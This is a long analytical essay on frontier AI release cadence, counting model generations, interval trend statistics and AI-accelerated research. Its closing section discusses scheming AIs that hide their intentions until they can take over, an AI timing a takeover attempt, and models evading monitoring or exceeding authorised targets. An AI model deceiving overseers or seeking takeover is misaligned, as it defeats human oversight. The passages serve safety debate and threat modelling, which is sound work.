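None of the four rules directly measures what alignment researchers can learn from a release. For these researchers, a release counts as a new trial if it could show a failure that its predecessor could not, or if the developer has changed a training method and needs to find out whether the change worked.

A small update can pass this test because a slight gain in reliability can make a long task possible. Suppose a break-in takes 200 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 13% of attempts. If an update raises its accuracy per step to 99.5%, it succeeds in 37%. Researchers might never have seen the older model finish, so they wouldn't have learned what it would do next.

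Iacono similarly argues that a new model may barely improve on one test and still cross a practical threshold in another kind of work. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 scored 15.1 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. An agent that can finish more jobs on a computer has more opportunities to do something its user didn't authorise.

OpenAI considers point releases large enough to need testing. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks, and has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

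Updates can also pass by testing a new method, as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did with reinforcement learning.

A new whole number doesn't guarantee a more capable model or a new method. GPT-5.1 scored 0.4 points below GPT-5. Calling it GPT-6 would have made it a new generation by name, but it would have been a new trial only if OpenAI had changed its training in some important way.

Claude 5 barely counted as new for organisations that already had Claude Mythos Preview, a model of similar ability. For them, the main novelty in Fable 5 was its classifiers, which block dangerous requests. Researchers should test the classifiers too, but a blocked request is little evidence about the underlying model's aims.

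GPT-6 Astra passes mainly because OpenAI could use it to check whether changes in training had stopped its models from going beyond their authorised targets. That check would have been worthwhile even if Astra were no more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fixed steps suit this purpose best of the four rules, but a step the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is too big. Researchers who waited for a full step would have had only one new trial between March 2023 and late 2026, and would not have counted the arrival of reasoning models as a separate event. A step of five points, or roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, is more useful and still larger than the usual uncertainty in a score.

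If we start from GPT-4 and count a record only when it is at least five points above the last one counted, five models qualify by June 2026: o1-mini, o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Only GPT-5 has a new whole number. The five models were released 147 days apart on average. GPT-6 Astra narrowly misses being the sixth.

The number of models on the list is more reliable than the choice of models. o3-pro missed the list by less than 0.2 points. If it had scored slightly higher, the last three models would have been o3-pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, but the list would still have had five models.

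A developer can apply the same rule to its own models, which avoids the problem with counting industry records. For Anthropic, it also gives five models after Claude 3 Opus: the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Developers may also be able to include unreleased models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the system card and discusses an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", which suggests OpenAI now keeps its own version of the scale.

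Researchers should also count any release that tests an important change in training without gaining five points. Outsiders will miss some of these releases because developers disclose so little about their methods, so a developer's own staff can make a more accurate count than anyone else.

Researchers also can't tell whether an old result holds for a new release unless somebody repeats the test. In Iacono's audit of 40 studies, 35 included a model family that already had a newer version when the study appeared. Only three clearly reran any of their tests on a successor. Iacono didn't choose the studies at random, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Only seven of the 40 gave the precise version of the model they tested, which makes the other comparisons hard to repeat.

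## Whether the intervals have shortened

Flagship releases have become more frequent at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the intervals between whole-number versions show no clear trend at any lab. Popular figures of one new frontier model every week or two combine releases from several companies, and often count different sizes of a model separately, so they exaggerate how much each company has sped up.

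### The labs side by side

This table gives each developer's intervals between whole-number versions in order, then its average interval between flagship releases over its last two full generations. All figures are in days.

| Developer | Whole-number intervals, oldest first | Mean flagship interval, previous generation | Mean flagship interval, latest generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 248, 469, 1,020, 877, 392 | 175 | 56 |
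| Anthropic | 119, 237, 444, 383 | 111 | 55 |
| Google | 371, 342, 329 | 171 | 165 |
| Meta | 144, 275, 352, 368 | 88 | 368 |
| DeepSeek | 233, 484 | 117 | 81 |

The flagship averages depend on which models count as flagships. Including o1-preview, o1 and o3 lowers OpenAI's average from 175 days to 110, and including the Flash models lowers Google's from 165 to 55. DeepSeek's average of 117 days includes V2.5, which Epoch AI dates to 6 September 2024. Meta released nothing between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, so its latest flagship interval is the same as its latest whole-number interval.

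Google's intervals between whole-number versions are the only ones that have shortened every time, and they have shortened by just 42 days in total. OpenAI's latest interval is less than half as long as its previous one, but still longer than the interval before GPT-2. Meta's and DeepSeek's intervals have grown every time.

Developers disclose too little about new base models for anyone to find a trend in the intervals between them. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of capability fell once, when reasoning models arrived. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen linearly, so that time has stayed about the same.

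### Trend tests

The Mann-Kendall test compares every interval in a sequence with every later one, adding one point when the later interval is longer and subtracting one when it is shorter. The total, S, should be near zero if there is no trend. The p-value is the probability of a total at least as far from zero as the observed one if the intervals came in random order.

| Sequence | Intervals | S | Largest possible S | Two-sided p |
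|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT whole-number versions | 5 | +2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Claude whole-number versions | 4 | +4 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini whole-number versions | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Llama and Muse whole-number versions | 4 | +6 | 6 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI flagships, GPT-4 to GPT-6 | 15 | −46 | 105 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI flagships, GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 7 | +1 | 21 | 1.0 |
| Opus models, Opus 4 to Opus 5.5 | 7 | −13 | 21 | 0.07 |
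| Best Claude, Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.8 | 10 | −29 | 45 | 0.01 |
| Capability records, o1-mini to Fable 5 | 12 | −20 | 66 | 0.2 |

The five GPT intervals show no trend. S is +2, and dating each model from the day people could use it without special approval changes it to −2, which is also too close to zero to indicate a trend. Google's three intervals are too few for the test to detect a trend, because three intervals in random order will steadily rise or steadily fall one time in three.

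The intervals between OpenAI's flagship releases shortened, but nearly all of the fall came before the end of 2025, and there is no trend from GPT-5 to GPT-6. The long sequence in the table includes o1-preview, o1 and o3, and without them the evidence of shortening is a little weaker (p = 0.06).

The Opus result is suggestive but could easily be chance. With nine tests, there is a good chance that at least one will have a p-value of 0.07 or lower even if nothing has changed. The sequence of best Claude models gives stronger evidence. It includes Sonnet models when they led, and it stops before Fable 5 so that the new tier can't create a trend. Its first four intervals average 111 days, and its last six average 62.

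New capability records have not clearly come faster since the first reasoning model, and they slowed in the summer of 2026, when no model beat Fable 5 for at least 84 days. Including that wait changes S to −12 out of 78, with a p-value of about 0.5.

### The published counts

On 22 September 2026, an animated chart of OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases spread widely on X. 新智元 reports that it showed the average interval between releases falling from 73 days in 2023 to 18 days in 2026. The chart included 42 major models released since the launch of ChatGPT, but 新智元 doesn't list them or say how they were chosen. Five releases in a year would average exactly 73 days, so the 2023 figure may rest on only five models. For 2026, 新智元 itself counted 14 flagship models in 265 days, an average of one every 19 days.

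Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared the chart and predicted a new model every day by early 2027. But an 18-day interval across two companies means each released a model about every 36 days.

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) covers a larger group, 67 flagship releases by seven labs between March 2023 and 16 July 2026, and explains its counting rule, which treats models launched together as one release. The average interval was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto calls the decline "largely a composition effect", meaning that more labs had begun releasing flagship models.

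The number of labs explains why the interval is so short, but it explains little of the fall since 2024. Segreto also gives averages for single labs. OpenAI's fell from 103 days in 2024 to 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 29. Adding the two companies' release rates gives their pooled interval in each year:

$$\frac{1}{103} + \frac{1}{116} \approx \frac{1}{55} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{35} + \frac{1}{29} \approx \frac{1}{16}$$

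The interval for these two companies fell from 55 days to 16, a factor of 3.4. For all seven labs it fell from 29 days to 8, a factor of 3.6. Including the other five labs therefore shortens the interval in both years but barely changes the factor by which it fell.

Extra tiers matter more. Segreto's averages for Anthropic match its release dates if the count includes Haiku 4.5 in 2025, and Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 in 2026. None of these was Anthropic's best model when it came out. The averages look different without the lesser models:

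| Count | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Segreto's average | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| Anthropic, flagships only | 116 | 68 | 41 |
| OpenAI, Segreto's average | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| OpenAI, flagships only | 103 | 57 | 51 |

Anthropic's average of 41 days still includes Fable 5, a new tier released 12 days after Opus 4.8. Without it, the average rises to 56 days, and the pooled interval for the two companies falls from 55 days in 2024 to 27 in 2026. Their releases therefore became about twice as frequent, rather than more than three times as frequent.

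Averaging within calendar years can also leave out a gap that spans the new year. Segreto's figures for Anthropic appear to omit the 73 days between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Including that gap would raise the 2026 average from 29 days to 36.

The most dramatic figures come from Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which an AI tool compiled from a public release tracker. It covers ten labs and gives an average interval of 17.4 days in 2023, 6.6 in 2024 and 4.3 in 2025. Each average is the number of days in the year divided by that year's releases, which numbered 21, 55 and 84. Segreto counted only 24 releases in 2025. Keenable covers three more labs than Segreto, but these probably don't account for all 60 additional releases, so Keenable must have included many models that Segreto didn't consider flagships.

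Keenable's count also suggests that intervals are shortening more slowly. The tracker lists 55 releases in the first seven months of 2026, or one every 3.9 days, which is only slightly more frequent than in 2025. When Keenable counted only models that took the lead on one benchmark index, the average of the five most recent gaps fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, but had risen to 28 by July 2026.

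Counting every product makes the intervals even shorter. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* lists 32 OpenAI releases in 180 days, 18 from Google and 16 from Anthropic. Its entries include GPT-6.1 Terra Pro and GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal. Such a list helps people choose which product to buy, but few of its entries give researchers a more capable model to study.

### How long a model stays in the lead

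Epoch AI measured how long each model held the top score on its capability index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in early 2024. From then until June 2026, seventeen models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads was o1's, at 98 days. Tunguz (2026) gives a similar figure in *The AI Colander*, an average of 41 days. Epoch AI says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes in score.

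The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes the shorter leads since GPT-4 as a sign that competition has become fiercer. But in seven of the 12 changes of leading model between o1-mini and Fable 5, OpenAI replaced its own model. Measured by company, the leads over that period were much longer: 200 days for OpenAI, 16 for Google, 216 for OpenAI, 23 for Google and 180 for OpenAI. Competition may still have pushed OpenAI to release its improvements sooner.

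### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Mollick (2026), a business professor who writes about AI, proposed a test in June. If AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, the companies with this ability should release models and products more often. Mollick thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at other labs.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked the claim a day later by counting major releases at five labs. In the year to June 2026, it counted six from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, four from Google, two from DeepSeek and none from Meta. Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled. SwiftAlerts concluded that only these two labs were accelerating, although it noted that Google had sped up in the spring.

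SwiftAlerts excluded point releases from its count, but its examples of major releases include GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It also missed Muse Spark, which Meta had released in April 2026, and so said Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4. Segreto made the same mistake about Meta.

The difference between the two groups of labs also narrowed soon afterwards, when Meta resumed frequent updates and Google released several Flash models followed by Gemini 4. These labs may have started getting more help from AI too, but if so, a difference in release rates is a poor way to tell which companies have that help. SwiftAlerts acknowledged that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could produce the same pattern.

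METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides much more direct evidence. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup.

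Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but its estimates are very uncertain. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

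Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

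METR measured how fast capability improved, though, and a lab that improves its models twice as fast could keep the same release schedule and make each step larger. The timing also suggests that AI wasn't the main reason Anthropic's releases became more frequent. The wait for a new best Claude had already fallen from 125 days to 55 by September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. The next four waits were 56, 73, 70 and 42 days.

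According to Anthropic figures reported by 新智元, Claude could independently lead less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August. AI may therefore have contributed to the shorter Opus intervals since May, but it's unlikely to explain a change a year earlier.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that AI was helping researchers enough to explain Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers had said in February that Opus 4.6 typically doubled their productivity, and their average estimate for Mythos was a fourfold increase. He was sceptical of these figures because an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

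OpenAI's record also gives little support to Mollick's test. According to 新智元, by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every one worked by its human researchers. Yet the company's flagship releases had not become more frequent over the previous year.

The gain from each release helps show whether shorter intervals reflect faster research or smaller updates. From Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5, a new best Claude arrived every 96 days on average and scored 3.4 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the previous best. From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, the average gain was 3.1 points every 51 days, so Anthropic was making almost the same gains in about half the time.

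OpenAI's gains per release shrank as its releases became about twice as frequent. Counting the reasoning models, flagships from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added an average of 3.0 points each, while those from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol added 1.9. OpenAI's overall pace rose only from about 10 points a year to 12, so most of the increase in frequency came from dividing progress into smaller updates.

### Other reasons for more frequent releases

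Post-training best explains when the intervals shortened. It lets a developer release a better model without a new pretraining run, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's intervals shortened in the year after the first reasoning models. Segreto points out that a lab can switch from rare, large releases to frequent, small ones only once. That limit would also explain why OpenAI's intervals stopped shortening.

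In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days. According to a report relayed by 凤凰网, Sam Altman told CNBC that week that everyone was speeding up, partly because people were back from their summer holidays. The holidays can't explain a change that has lasted for years, though they might explain a busy September.

Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at Notre Dame, told CNBC that the timing was no coincidence. He said developers were competing for customers' budgets and wanted to show that they were keeping up, especially Anthropic and OpenAI, which were preparing to go public. Noah Faro, who leads technology at the start-up Farsight, said that companies can guess when a rival is about to launch by watching how much cloud computing is available. Such competition can bunch releases together without increasing their number. The median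 interval would then shorten even if each lab released the same number of models as before.

The labs also have far more money to spend. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. More money lets a company develop several models at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. METR found that training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's faster progress, but funding more teams could still make releases more frequent.

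Some releases may also be partly marketing. Zhen Lu, who runs the AI company Runpod, told CNBC that companies have to keep attracting attention and that customers now suffer from "model fatigue". Faro said that most of that week's releases were updates to existing models, with GPT-6 Astra the exception. Marketing can affect the timing and name of an update, but it can't easily explain Anthropic's steady gains on a broad set of benchmarks.

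Faster releases don't guarantee that anyone will learn more from each model. Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the start-up Clockwork Systems, said that if his company wanted to compare ten models for a task, it might test only five because testing uses valuable computing power.

### What makes the intervals longer

In August 2026, frontier model releases seemed to have stalled. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed several possible reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic had held models back over security risks, some of the labs' employees were calling for slower development, and the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their release. Siegler also considered business reasons, such as controlling costs before a share sale or a shortage of computing capacity. Two weeks later, in early September, releases from the four labs ended the lull.

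The government's plan began with a June 2026 executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In July, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* described government permission as the only important question about a new model.

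A review before every release would not necessarily make every interval longer. If $I$ is the interval that a developer planned between two models, and the reviews delay them by $d_1$ and $d_2$ days, the actual interval is

$$I + d_2 - d_1$$

Suppose a lab plans a release every 60 days and a government review starts to delay each one by 30 days. The first delayed model arrives 90 days after the previous one, but the next arrives 60 days later, because both were delayed equally. The delays change later intervals only if some reviews take longer than others. A lab might also decide that small updates aren't worth a review and combine them into larger ones, which would lengthen its intervals permanently.

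OpenAI's intervals have been somewhat longer since the order. The three that ended after June lasted 77, 56 and 75 days, an average of 69, compared with an average of 52 for the five before them. Safety pauses and extra testing overlapped with the government's reviews, so the framework's effect is hard to isolate. Anthropic's two Opus intervals since the order average 59 days, almost the same as the 56-day average of the two before it.

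## How many generations remain

The number of generations that fit into a period is the length of the period divided by the interval between generations:

$$N = \frac{T}{D}$$

Here $T$ is the time available and $D$ is the interval. For an illustrative three years, the answer ranges from 1.2 to 255, depending on the interval:

| Unit and interval | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number GPT versions, 877 days apart (GPT-4 to GPT-5) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
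| Whole-number GPT versions, 392 days apart (GPT-5 to GPT-6) | 0.9 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Capability steps as large as GPT-4 to GPT-5, 1.7 years apart | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Flagship releases from one lab, 56 days apart | 6.5 | 20 | 65 |
| Releases from ten labs pooled, 4.3 days apart | 85 | 255 | 850 |

The capability steps assume that the best score on Epoch AI's index keeps rising by 14 points a year. The pooled row uses Keenable's average for 2025. The 56-day interval is OpenAI's, and Anthropic's is almost the same. Google's 165-day average, which leaves out the Flash models, gives fewer than seven flagships in three years. The last column covers ten years, which is longer than the GPT series has existed, so it deserves little weight.

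Nobody knows the right value of $T$. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given milestone can shift quickly. In about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The formula can give a fraction, but the number of releases is a whole number that also depends on the age of the latest model. On 5 December 2026, GPT-6 was 93 days old. If OpenAI keeps releasing a new generation every 392 days, GPT-9 will come out on 22 November 2029, and the three years from 5 December 2026 will include three new generations. If the interval returns to 877 days, those three years will include only GPT-7, in January 2029.

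### If the intervals keep shrinking

Suppose the next interval is $D$ and each later interval is $r$ times the one before it. The first $n$ intervals then take

$$D + Dr + Dr^2 + \dots + Dr^{n-1} = \frac{D(1-r^n)}{1-r}$$

Setting this total equal to $T$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(1 - \dfrac{T(1-r)}{D}\right)}{\ln r}$$

If $r$ is less than 1, the total stays below $D/(1-r)$, however many intervals are added. The formula therefore has no finite answer when $T$ is at least $D/(1-r)$.

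OpenAI's last two whole-number intervals fell from 877 days to 392, a ratio of 0.447. If that ratio held, the next interval would be 175 days and GPT-7 would arrive on 25 February 2027. GPT-8 would follow in May, GPT-9 in June and GPT-10 in early July. The limit is

$$\frac{175}{1 - 0.447} \approx 317 \text{ days}$$

after GPT-6, so OpenAI would release an endless series of GPT generations before 17 July 2027. The count rises very steeply near the limit. The first 300 days after GPT-6 would contain 3.7 generations and the first 316 days would contain 7.4.

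This obviously won't happen, and the absurd result comes from relying on one ratio, which depends on just three release dates. The GPT series has three other ratios between neighbouring intervals, and each gives a different forecast for the three years after GPT-6:

| Change in interval | Ratio | Next interval | Generations in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 248 to 469 days | 1.89 | 741 days | 1.3 |
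| 469 to 1,020 days | 2.17 | 853 days | 1.2 |
| 1,020 to 877 days | 0.86 | 337 days | 4.0 |
| 877 to 392 days | 0.45 | 175 days | no finite answer |

The average ratio, by geometric mean, is 1.12. Using it would make the intervals lengthen slowly and give 2.3 generations in three years.

The ratio also depends on how OpenAI names its models. If it had released GPT-4.5 as GPT-5, the last two intervals would have been 716 and 553 days, and the infinite series of intervals would end in October 2031 instead of July 2027.

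Whole-number versions also can't outnumber flagship releases, because each one is a flagship. If the intervals between generations shrank at the latest ratio until they matched OpenAI's current 56 days between flagships, then stayed there, OpenAI would release about 17 GPT generations in three years. From then on, every flagship would have a new whole number. Unless research also sped up, most of these generations would be no bigger an advance than today's point releases.

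### How little five intervals establish

Averaging all five GPT intervals avoids relying on the latest one alone. Their mean is 601 days, or about 20 months, which gives 1.8 generations in three years. But with only five intervals, the true long-run mean could be far from 601 days.

To estimate how far, a person has to assume something about how the intervals vary. One common choice is the exponential distribution, which describes the waits between events that happen at random but at a constant average rate. If $k$ intervals add up to $S$ days, the 95% range for the true mean $\mu$ is

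$$\frac{2S}{\chi^2_{0.975,\,2k}} \le \mu \le \frac{2S}{\chi^2_{0.025,\,2k}}$$

The $\chi^2$ terms are cut-off values from a standard statistical table. For five intervals, they are 20.5 and 3.25. The GPT intervals add up to 3,006 days, so the range for the mean interval is 294 to 1,852 days, or roughly 10 to 61 months. The expected number of generations in three years could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7.

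That range covers only uncertainty about the mean. Even if the mean were known to be exactly 601 days, under the exponential assumption there would be a 16% chance of no new generation in three years and an 11% chance of four or more.

The assumption that intervals are exponentially distributed is doubtful, because a developer needs time to build a model. Under this assumption, OpenAI would be as likely to release GPT-7 the day after GPT-6 as on any single day two years into the wait. With a mean of 601 days, about 15% of intervals would be shorter than 100 days, but OpenAI has never taken less than 248 days between whole-number versions. The actual intervals also vary less than the assumption implies. Their standard deviation is 331 days, about half the mean, whereas in an exponential distribution the two are equal.

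If we instead assume that the intervals follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the mean interval is about 6 to 33 months, or 1.1 to 5.7 generations in three years. This assumption isn't clearly better, because a bell curve allows negative intervals and five intervals are too few to check whether they follow one.

Both methods also assume that the same process produced all five intervals. This is hard to believe, because OpenAI trained GPT-1 on eight GPUs and GPT-6 reportedly on more than 100,000. The wait for GPT-2 is probably of very little use in predicting the wait for GPT-7.

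OpenAI's seven flagship intervals since GPT-5 are somewhat more informative because they are more alike. They give 8 to 37 releases in three years if intervals are assumed to follow an exponential distribution, and 14 to 34 if they are assumed to follow a bell curve. Neither range overlaps with those for whole-number versions, so the choice of what to count matters more than the uncertainty from small samples.

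### Forecasts made from release charts

Segreto calculated that if the average interval between releases from seven labs kept halving every year, a new frontier model would appear every day by 2029. Because the interval halves once a year, rather than shrinking with every release, this forecast never produces an endless series. With $T$ and the current interval $D_0$ both in years, the number of releases is

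$$N = \frac{2^T - 1}{D_0 \ln 2}$$

Starting from eight days, that gives about 460 releases in three years, compared with 137 if the interval stays at eight days.

Segreto called the simple extrapolation partly a trap and also projected each lab separately. If their trends continued, Anthropic would reach one model release a day around 2031 and OpenAI in 2033. Google would reach that rate in 2029 if it repeated its fastest year, but never at its slower 2026 pace. These dates are too far off to check, and Segreto doubted them because labs would need a new way to shorten their intervals further.

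Emad Mostaque forecast that a new model would be released every day by early 2027. According to 新智元, he credited the idea to someone called Alex and said it would happen "at this rate". But the chart he was sharing doesn't support that date. The average interval between releases on the chart fell by a factor of about four in three years, to 18 days. At that rate, it would take another six years to reach one day, in about 2032.

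The forecast looked most plausible in the week he made it. Last Week in AI (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released five models between them from 22 to 29 September, most of them mid-tier or cheaper. The pace then slowed, and between then and 5 December the two companies released only two new flagships, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with some cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 5.5. Some of the autumn's releases competed mainly on price. Willison lists GPT-6 Luna, Meta's Muse Ember and Haiku 5.5 at the same starting price of $0.10 per million input tokens.

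Including more companies brings the rate closer to one a day. 新智元 found at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers between January and 22 September 2026. Adding the 14 from OpenAI and Anthropic gives one release about every six days, so releases would have to become six times as frequent within a few months for Mostaque to be right.

On looser counts, Mostaque's forecast had come true before he made it. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* (2026) lists 36 new models in April 2026 (more than one a day), 59 in September (about two a day) and 34 in October. LLMReference's *The LLM market, this week* (2026) counts 147 launches by 71 labs in 30 days, almost five a day, including small translation models. Tunguz (2026) put the August rate lower, at two new models every three days. The forecast can't be scored without a definition of "model", but on any definition close to "flagship"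 it was far from coming true in early December.

Forecasts that assume no change in pace have done better. dogesator repeated the interval between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and missed GPT-5's release by less than five months. Epoch AI's straight line for the best capability score has also held up so far. To estimate how far a new record might fall from the line, Epoch AI refitted it to 500 resampled versions of the data and added the usual scatter of records around it. For GPT-6 Astra's release date, this gave a 90% range of 162 to 171, and Astra scored 166. The range for a record set on 1 January 2027 is 166 to 176. Because the line predicts the best model's capability, a person can use it to count fixed steps in capability without knowing how many releases each step will take.

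### Few large trials or many small ones

The difference between a low count and a high one matters most in a dispute about whether people can make AI safe by trial and error. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that "we have more than one chance to get it right". The book he was answering, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for an almost total ban on AI development.

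Barak describes the future as a sequence of models whose capabilities grow with no clear point at which one becomes superintelligent. At each stage, developers have to apply what they learned from earlier problems to a slightly harder one. He expects several companies to keep releasing models quickly, which would make the difference between consecutive models fairly small. If alignment fails, he expects a series of growing disasters first, so humanity would have had many chances to get it right and missed them all.

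This view requires two assumptions about what people learn from each release. One is that dangerous tendencies become visible early. Barak thinks a habit of secretly pursuing other goals would grow or shrink gradually between models, and that researchers could observe it long before any model could take over. He thinks a model is unlikely to behave perfectly while waiting for a much later one to act. The other assumption is that most of what works on one model will work on the next.

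In the comments on Barak's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned both. He expected researchers to be able to study scheming to some extent, but warned that there might not be many distinct, capable scheming models to study because they are expensive to make. He added that lessons from them might not transfer, and that a rapid speed-up in AI research could leave very little time.

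Greenblatt also described a case in which extra releases wouldn't help. Suppose any scheming AI above capability level X can reliably hide its intentions, and AIs can take over at a much higher level, Y. If the schemers are willing to wait for one another, researchers can study them only below X but need methods that work up to Y. If X and Y were as far apart as GPT-4 and GPT-5, crossing the gap would take about 20 months at the current pace. One lab would release about 11 flagships in that time, and researchers couldn't detect scheming in any of them.

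Another commenter showed how steady progress can still produce a sudden failure. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when it believes the chance is 23%, so it behaves well for 22 days. A cautious company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18. The company would get its evidence early, but with an 18% risk of losing control. If the AI waited until it believed it had a 99% chance, the same trick would lead it to try with a 94% chance of success.

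Barak replied that many copies of each model would be running and several companies would have similar models, so some attempts would probably be detected. A high count of generations pooled across companies makes detection more likely, provided the models don't all have the same hidden problem.

Kokotajlo agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous, but thought it would be too fast to provide useful warnings. He didn't expect an AI to take over its company's data centre, get caught and be shut down before another AI succeeded. He wrote that if he did expect several such failures, he would also expect several opportunities to learn how to control AIs of that power.

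Yudkowsky has long argued that alignment has to work on what he calls the first critical try, however many models come before it. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties this idea to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Replying to Barak, Yudkowsky wrote that people can learn from failures before that point, but that afterwards "failure kills the observer". Even if AIs reach that point gradually, lessons from before it still have to hold after it.

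Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this with the Mars Observer, a space probe that cost $813 million. NASA had experience with earlier probes, tested its equipment on Earth and understood the relevant physics. It still lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had built up in its pipes during the 11-month flight. Yudkowsky accepts that NASA had learned a great deal from earlier missions, but argues that it hadn't learned enough. He thinks the change from an AI that can't defeat humanity to one that can is much larger than the change from a test chamber to space, partly because the AI can recognise the difference and may behave differently, just as someone who handles $10 honestly may still steal a billion.

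A simple model helps separate these positions. Suppose developers find and fix a fraction $f$ of the remaining visible flaws with each release, while a share $h$ of the original flaws stays hidden until a model is able to take over. After $n$ releases, the share of flaws remaining is

$$R = h + (1-h)(1-f)^n$$

If no flaws are hidden ($h = 0$), developers with three releases must fix 78% of the remaining flaws at each release to get down to 1%. With 20 releases the figure falls to 21%, and with 255 it falls to about 2%. But if 5% of the flaws are hidden, no number of releases will bring the total below 5%. Barak's optimism requires $h$ to be close to zero and $f$ to be reasonably high even for small updates. Yudkowsky's argument requires only one fatal hidden flaw. The model favors the optimists' case because it leaves out new flaws, such as GPT-6 Astra's greater ability to evade monitoring.

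In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Greenblatt and the researcher Sam Marks both called this a quantitative disagreement about how useful it is to work on weaker models. Marks expects several critical tries, each with some chance of irreversible catastrophe, and thinks earlier work can reduce that chance. On this view, more releases aren't necessarily safer. For example, three large steps with a 10% risk each carry a total risk of 27%. Dividing the same progress into 20 smaller steps reduces the total only if the risk of each step is below about 1.6%.

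Anthropic's record in 2025 is good evidence that developers can learn from small releases. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports a large improvement in alignment over six months. To measure it, an AI auditor tried to make each model misbehave and an AI judge assessed the result. Leike found Claude Sonnet 4.5 much better aligned than Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Opus 4.5 better still. One type of misbehaviour by models acting as agents fell to almost zero after fairly simple changes in training. All of these models belong to the fourth Claude generation, so counting only whole-number versions would give no new trials in that period.

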